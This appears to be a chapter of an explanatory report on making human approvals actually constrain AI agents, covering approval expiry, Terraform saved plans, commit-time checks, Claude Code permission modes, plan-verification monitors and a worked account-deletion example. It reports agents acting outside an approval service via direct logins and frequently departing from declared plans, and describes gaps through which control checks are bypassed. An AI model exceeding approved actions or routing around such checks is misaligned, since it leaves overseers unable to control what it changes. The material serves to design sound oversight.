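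How long an approval should last depends on the job. In the *xChk* system, an agent has about 15 minutes after approval to carry out the action. That suits a payment, but it would rule out a deletion that has to wait for customers to reply. An approval that is valid only for a short window at the planned time limits misuse nearly as well, provided the program also checks for changes since the approval.

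Single use is hard to enforce because a network failure can hide a success. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, the agent may pay again. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark where frontier models, in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes, repeated a write that was still in progress or had arrived twice. Attaching a unique key to every write, so the receiving system could recognise a repeat, cut the duplicate rate from 28 to 4 per cent.

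The harness should take that key from the approval, not from the text of the request. Wang and colleagues point out that a model rewrites its request each time, so a second attempt may be worded differently and get a different key. EffectMatch marks an approval as used when the first worker claims it, so any retry or competing worker finds it already used.

### Terraform's saved plans

Terraform has offered a basic version of this for years. The command `terraform plan -out=cleanup.tfplan` saves the plan in a file. The reviewer can read it with `terraform show`, and `terraform apply cleanup.tfplan` then carries out that plan without prompting for confirmation.

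If no saved plan file is named, `terraform apply` computes a new plan and prompts the user to confirm it. With `-auto-approve`, it carries out the new plan without prompting. An agent that shows a reviewer one plan and then runs `terraform apply -auto-approve` may therefore make changes that nobody has seen.

Terraform also refuses to apply an out-of-date plan. Its state file has a serial number that rises whenever the recorded state changes. A saved plan is tied to the version of the state it started from, and if the state has changed since then, Terraform reports that the plan is stale and stops. A plan can normally be used only once, because applying it changes the state.

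Terraform's check sometimes rejects a plan unnecessarily, because a change to an unrelated server in the same state file also makes the plan stale. It also misses changes that a colleague makes to a server by hand on the cloud provider's website, because those don't alter the state file. A company can catch many such changes by computing a fresh plan just before execution and comparing it with the approved one.

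Terraform doesn't record who approved a saved plan or when the approval expires, and it doesn't stop an agent with access to the folder from replacing the file. The company has to add those controls, for example by storing the file's fingerprint with the approval and letting a separate program run `terraform apply`.

### Checking again at the moment of execution

Evidence, like plans, can go out of date. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies agents that make lasting changes based on evidence that was valid earlier, such as a snapshot of a web page, an approval or another worker's result. Wang and colleagues give a simple case from software releases, in which a team tests one version and releases the next, so even a sound test doesn't show whether the version customers receive works.

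Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, proposes a service that checks every proposal just before it takes effect. Agents can work from old data for hours, but they can't change anything themselves. Each proposal states the requested action, the evidence, and what the work depended on, including company policies, facts about the case, and the versions of the model and tools. The service compares these with the current state and returns one of five results:

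| Result | When it applies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Everything the proposal depends on is current, and it passes the current checks | The service records the action and sends it |
| Reject as stale | Something the proposal depends on has changed | The agent loads the current state and does the work again |
| Reject on verification | The proposal fails the current checks | The agent reworks it, or the service blocks it or refers it to someone |
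| Duplicate | The service has already decided on this action | The service returns the earlier result and doesn't act twice |
| Unavailable | The agent can't reach the service | The action waits |

Databases have long used the same method, called optimistic concurrency control. Many users work at once without locking each other out, and the database checks for conflicts only when someone tries to save. Salas extends the method to policies and to irreversible actions, such as sending a message.

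Unlike Terraform, the service ignores changes unrelated to the proposal. In one test, a company was checking a new supplier's legal identity and tax papers when the tax standard changed. In all three runs, the service discarded the tax check and had the agent repeat it, but kept the legal check.

In another test, all 18 actions that the service authorised took place, and no others. Salas then gave agents direct logins to the outside system, and the agents took eight more actions that were missing from the service's records. Comparing those records with the outside system's log revealed all eight within about an eighth of a second, but they had already happened. The check therefore depends on the agent having no other way to act, which is another reason to keep the deletion login away from it.

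The evidence is limited to a prototype by a single author, who ran it on one machine with workflows he wrote himself. The service checks only dependencies that somebody has declared. If nobody had listed unpaid invoices as a reason to keep an account, it would accept a request to delete the account of a customer who had just received a bill.

Salas's rules may be too strict for work that a person has already approved. Under the default rules, a proposal can become stale if the model preparing it is replaced halfway through the job. That makes sense when software alone decides whether to accept the result, but once the data owner has approved a fixed list and a tested script, it hardly matters whether the model that prepared them is still in service.

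The program should also check the people and permissions involved. When someone approves a held action in *Right to History*, the system runs the full set of checks again, because the agent's permissions may have changed during the wait. The approver's position can change too, so the company should decide in advance whether the data owner's approval still counts if she moves to another department before the deletion.

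### What approving a plan permits in Claude Code

A reviewer often approves a plan in ordinary language instead of a fixed script and list. In Claude Code, approving a plan ends plan mode and switches the session to another permission mode. Anthropic's documentation describes the choice as one between modes, not as permission for the steps in the plan, so what the agent may do next depends on the mode:

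- **Auto mode:** The classifier judges the agent's actions against the user's request, which is often broader than the plan.
- **Automatic acceptance of edits:** Claude Code offers this if auto mode is unavailable. The agent can edit files in the working folder without asking, and can also run common file commands there, including `rm`, which deletes files.
- **Bypass mode:** Claude Code offers this in place of auto mode if the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled. It removes nearly all further prompts for the session.
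- **Manual approval:** The user reviews each edit individually.

Unless the user approves actions manually, the agent usually has permission to do more than the plan describes. For example, a user who approves a plan to change one file and accepts edits automatically has also allowed the agent to delete most other files in the project. This may be reasonable for code under version control, but it wouldn't be for customer records.

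Users can also approve a plan by accident. Shift+Tab normally switches modes, but at the approval prompt it approves the plan. An optional setting lets users clear the planning conversation when they approve. As with compaction, the agent may then lose a limit that the user stated only in conversation. It's safer to put such limits in the plan, which the user can edit before approving.

### Whether agents follow their plans

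Broad permission would matter less if agents reliably did what they had planned. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, using three openly available models on web, programming and simulated household tasks. (In the paper, "planning mode" means a strategy, such as following a fixed plan or dividing a task into sub-goals, not a permission setting.) Each model wrote a plan, then worked through the task one step at a time with the plan in view but not enforced.

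The agents carried out their declared steps in order in 12 to 68 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. They followed longer plans less often. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, the model Qwen3.6 followed 59 per cent of plans with four or five steps but only 5 per cent of those with more than ten.

These figures don't measure how often agents exceed an approval. Some departures from a plan are sensible reactions to new information, and nobody had told the agents the plan was a limit. The test also allowed extra actions between the planned steps, so a run could count as faithful even if the agent did something nobody had approved. The three models also aren't among the strongest available. Still, an approved plan that exists only as text in the model's input is a weak control.

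Enforcing the structure in software didn't make the agents less capable. When a separate program controlled the order of work, success rose from 48 to 92 per cent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 per cent on programming tasks. Some of these programs also revised the plan or tried several candidates, so enforcement probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and checks a plan mathematically before the agent uses any tool. A language model first helps translate a company's written policies into formal rules, which people then correct. The agent writes its plan in a small programming language, and a program called a verifier tests whether any path through the plan could break a rule or get stuck. For example, an airline's policy allows a cancellation only if the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip. If the plan doesn't check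 this, the verifier rejects it and the agent has to repair it.

While the agent works, a monitor checks each tool call against the same rules and blocks any call that would break one. The agent can then look in the plan for another way to proceed. On 207 tasks, Soteria's agents never broke the rules, whereas the best alternative complied at most 93 per cent of the time. Soteria also completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternatives.

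The perfect compliance follows largely from the design, since the monitor blocks the violations that the test counts. It doesn't show that the rules were complete. By default, Soteria enforces only the rules, so the agent may take steps that differ from the plan as long as they comply.

A rule such as "never delete an account with an unpaid invoice" would still let an agent delete thousands of accounts that the data owner never saw. Soteria has an optional strict mode that allows only the steps in the plan, which is closer to what an approval needs. Soteria can also proceed with a plan it has only partly verified, so a reviewer should ask which checks failed before relying on the word "verified".

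### The customers who log in

During the two weeks after the warning, 60 of the 39,300 customers log in. When the execution program starts on Tuesday at 02:00, their accounts no longer match the versions the data owner approved.

If her approval covers exactly 39,300 accounts, the program must stop and ask again. That is safest when any change could mean the whole proposal is wrong. Here it mostly causes delay, because the new list may be out of date before anyone can use it. Sixty logins in two weeks is about four a day. At a steady rate, the chance that nobody on the list logs in during the day after an approval is less than 2 per cent. Running the deletion within an hour of approval would raise that chance to about 84 per cent, but the data owner would have to be available at two in the morning or accept a deletion during working hours.

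She can avoid this by approving the list except for any account that has changed since the review. The program then skips the 60 and deletes the other 39,240. The result is the same as if the agent had submitted each account to Salas's service as a separate proposal, and the service had rejected 60 as stale and accepted the rest. It also fits the purpose of the warning, which was to let customers keep their accounts by logging in.

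The approval should let the program remove accounts from the list but never add any, even though more customers have passed the 24-month mark in the meantime. It should define what counts as a change, for instance a login, a new order or invoice, or an edit by staff. It should also require the program to stop and request approval again if more than 400 accounts (about 1 per cent of the list) drop out, because a fault may have altered the "last used" dates.

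Deleting fewer accounts than approved can still have an effect that nobody reviewed. Suppose one of the 60 customers was referred by someone who is still on the list to be deleted. Her account now stays open but loses its "referred by" value, which the approved diff didn't mention. The data owner can accept a few such cases in advance. But if the parts of a task depend on each other, as when moving money between two accounts, leaving one out could do serious damage, so the program should cancel the whole task.

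The rollback plan also needs correcting. Under the current plan, the engineer would restore everything if the number of deleted accounts differed from the approved diff. She would then undo a correct deletion of 39,240 accounts because the diff listed 39,300. The plan should instead call for a restore if the deleted and skipped accounts don't add up to 39,300.

The program also has to check each account in the same step as it deletes it. If it made a list of unchanged accounts at 02:00 and deleted them at 02:10, it would delete a customer who logged in at 02:05. The approved file therefore records each account's last-used date as well as its number, and the deletion compares them. In simplified form:

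```sql
DELETE FROM accounts a
  USING approved_list l
  WHERE a.account_id = l.account_id
    AND a.last_used = l.last_used;
```

If a login is updating a customer's account when the deletion reaches it, PostgreSQL by default waits for the update to finish and checks the date again. The date no longer matches, so PostgreSQL doesn't delete the account. The full script also checks for new invoices and edits. It locks the matching accounts before copying anything, so the archive, the export and the deletion all cover the same customers.

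On Tuesday morning the data owner finds a short report from the execution program. The program deleted 39,240 accounts and skipped 60, which the report lists. The approval can't be used again, and the login that could delete accounts has expired. For the next 30 days the engineer on call can restore the account of any customer who writes in to complain.
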